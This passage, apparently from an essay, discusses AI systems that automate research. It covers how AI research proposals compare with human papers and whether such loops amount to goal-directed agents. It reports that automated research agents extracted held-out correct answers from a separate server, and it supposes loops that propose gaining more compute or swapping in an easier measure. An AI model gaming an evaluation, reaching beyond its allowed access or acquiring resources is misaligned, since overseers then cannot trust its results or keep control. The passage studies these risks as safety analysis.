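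One of the cases concerns large models made of many "experts", only some of which fit in fast memory, and fetching the others causes delays. A human paper retrained the part of the network that picks the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI proposal left the network unchanged and added a system to predict which experts it would need next. Zhong and colleagues give a second case in which the AI proposal also adds a system around the model, while the human paper changes the model itself. A judge given only proposals that add something around a model could never choose one that changes the model.

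Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, so stronger models might do better. But Zhong and colleagues found little sign that newer models did better. The two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four later ones, even though the later models may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training.

### Whether AI should match human choices

Matching has some appeal as a standard because it doesn't depend on one reviewer's opinion and it reflects what thousands of researchers thought was worth months of their time. But a system that matched them perfectly would mostly propose work that somebody was about to do anyway. About 95 percent of the human papers had no match for their approach among the other human papers they were compared with, and that isn't a sign of bad taste. The human researchers could also react to what happened in 2026, while the AI systems had only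 the literature up to 2025.

IdeaTaste found that a model can match more human ideas without writing better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek's proposals matched far fewer but scored 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

Zhong and colleagues therefore asked whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half proposals and half papers from 2026, without being told which were which. On expected success, proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below the papers, and unmatched proposals scored 26 points below them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that unmatched proposals are mostly weaker directions.

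That is reasonable evidence, but it relies on reviewers' ability to predict success, which was poor in Si and colleagues' experiment. The reviewers of IdeaTaste's documents also labeled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-written, compared with 39 percent of the human papers, so prejudice against AI ideas could have affected the scores. And the human papers came from projects that had gone well enough to be published, while nobody had tried the proposals. Carrying out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals to see which did better would be more convincing.

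### Whether the loop is an agent

These systems are relevant to an older argument about AI safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people could automate research, including AI research, without building a single agent with its own goals. One service would propose designs, another would test them and a third would compare the results. Each would do a bounded task within a bounded budget and then stop, while people decided the purpose of the whole system.

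The essayist Gwern had already argued against relying on such tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), for two reasons. A system that can act without waiting for a person is faster and therefore worth more economically. A system also becomes more intelligent if it can choose what to try, because it learns more when it picks its own data, computations and experiments.

Choosing each run based on earlier results can require far fewer runs than fixing the list in advance. Suppose a training method works up to some setting and fails above it, and the threshold could be in any of 1,000 places. A fixed list would have to cover nearly every setting to find the threshold exactly. A system that chooses runs one at a time can halve the remaining range with each result, so it needs only 10.

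Drexler has a good answer to this example. A few lines of code can halve a range, and nobody worries that such code has goals of its own. The whole gain came from reacting to results, which didn't require lasting goals.

A loop that stores project states and re-ranks them is still an agent in one sense, because it acts, observes the result and acts again to raise a score. Under the conditions of Gittins's theorem, a set of scorers that each evaluate one project will together behave exactly like a planner that maximizes total reward over the whole future. So a system can pursue a distant goal effectively even if no part of it represents that goal.

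For safety, it matters more whether anything in the system has a reason to resist people who want to inspect, redirect or stop it. On this point, the case for Drexler's design is fairly strong. People can read DeepScientist's records and scores in a database, and if they change the weights, the next cycle uses the new ones. The reviewer model stops after producing its three numbers. A long project doesn't need one long-lived agent either. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that pursues an objective for up to 12 hours over 200 separate agent runs, by passing findings through a shared, structured record. Splitting the work also need not be inefficient, since in TasteVal a model that chose experiments without running them did about as well as one that did both.

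The best reply on Gwern's side is that developers will keep removing the boundaries because they get in the way. Anthropic's team found that its automated researchers did worse with a fixed workflow than when they could decide for themselves when to run a quick check and when to commit. The supposedly bounded parts can also have a lot of freedom. DeepScientist's coding agent has full permissions inside its sandbox and access to the internet. Anthropic kept the correct answers on a separate server, but its agents still extracted some of them.

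A shared record can reinforce a bias even if every component of the system is short-lived. *EvoScientist* (2026) combines an Elo tournament with a lasting memory of which directions worked and which failed. If a judge in such a system overrates some kind of idea and the memory records those high ratings as successes, each generation of proposals will contain more of that kind, even if no component is designed to favor it. Testing the ideas properly would correct much of this bias, but only to the extent that the tests measure what people want.

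The answer also depends on which proposals the loop may consider. As long as people set the problem, the measure and the budget, the loop can only rank ways of doing what they asked. A less restricted loop could also propose getting more processor time, or replacing the measure with one that is easier to satisfy. Like the probe, these proposals are worth little by themselves, but a judge who counted their effect on every later project might well rank them first.
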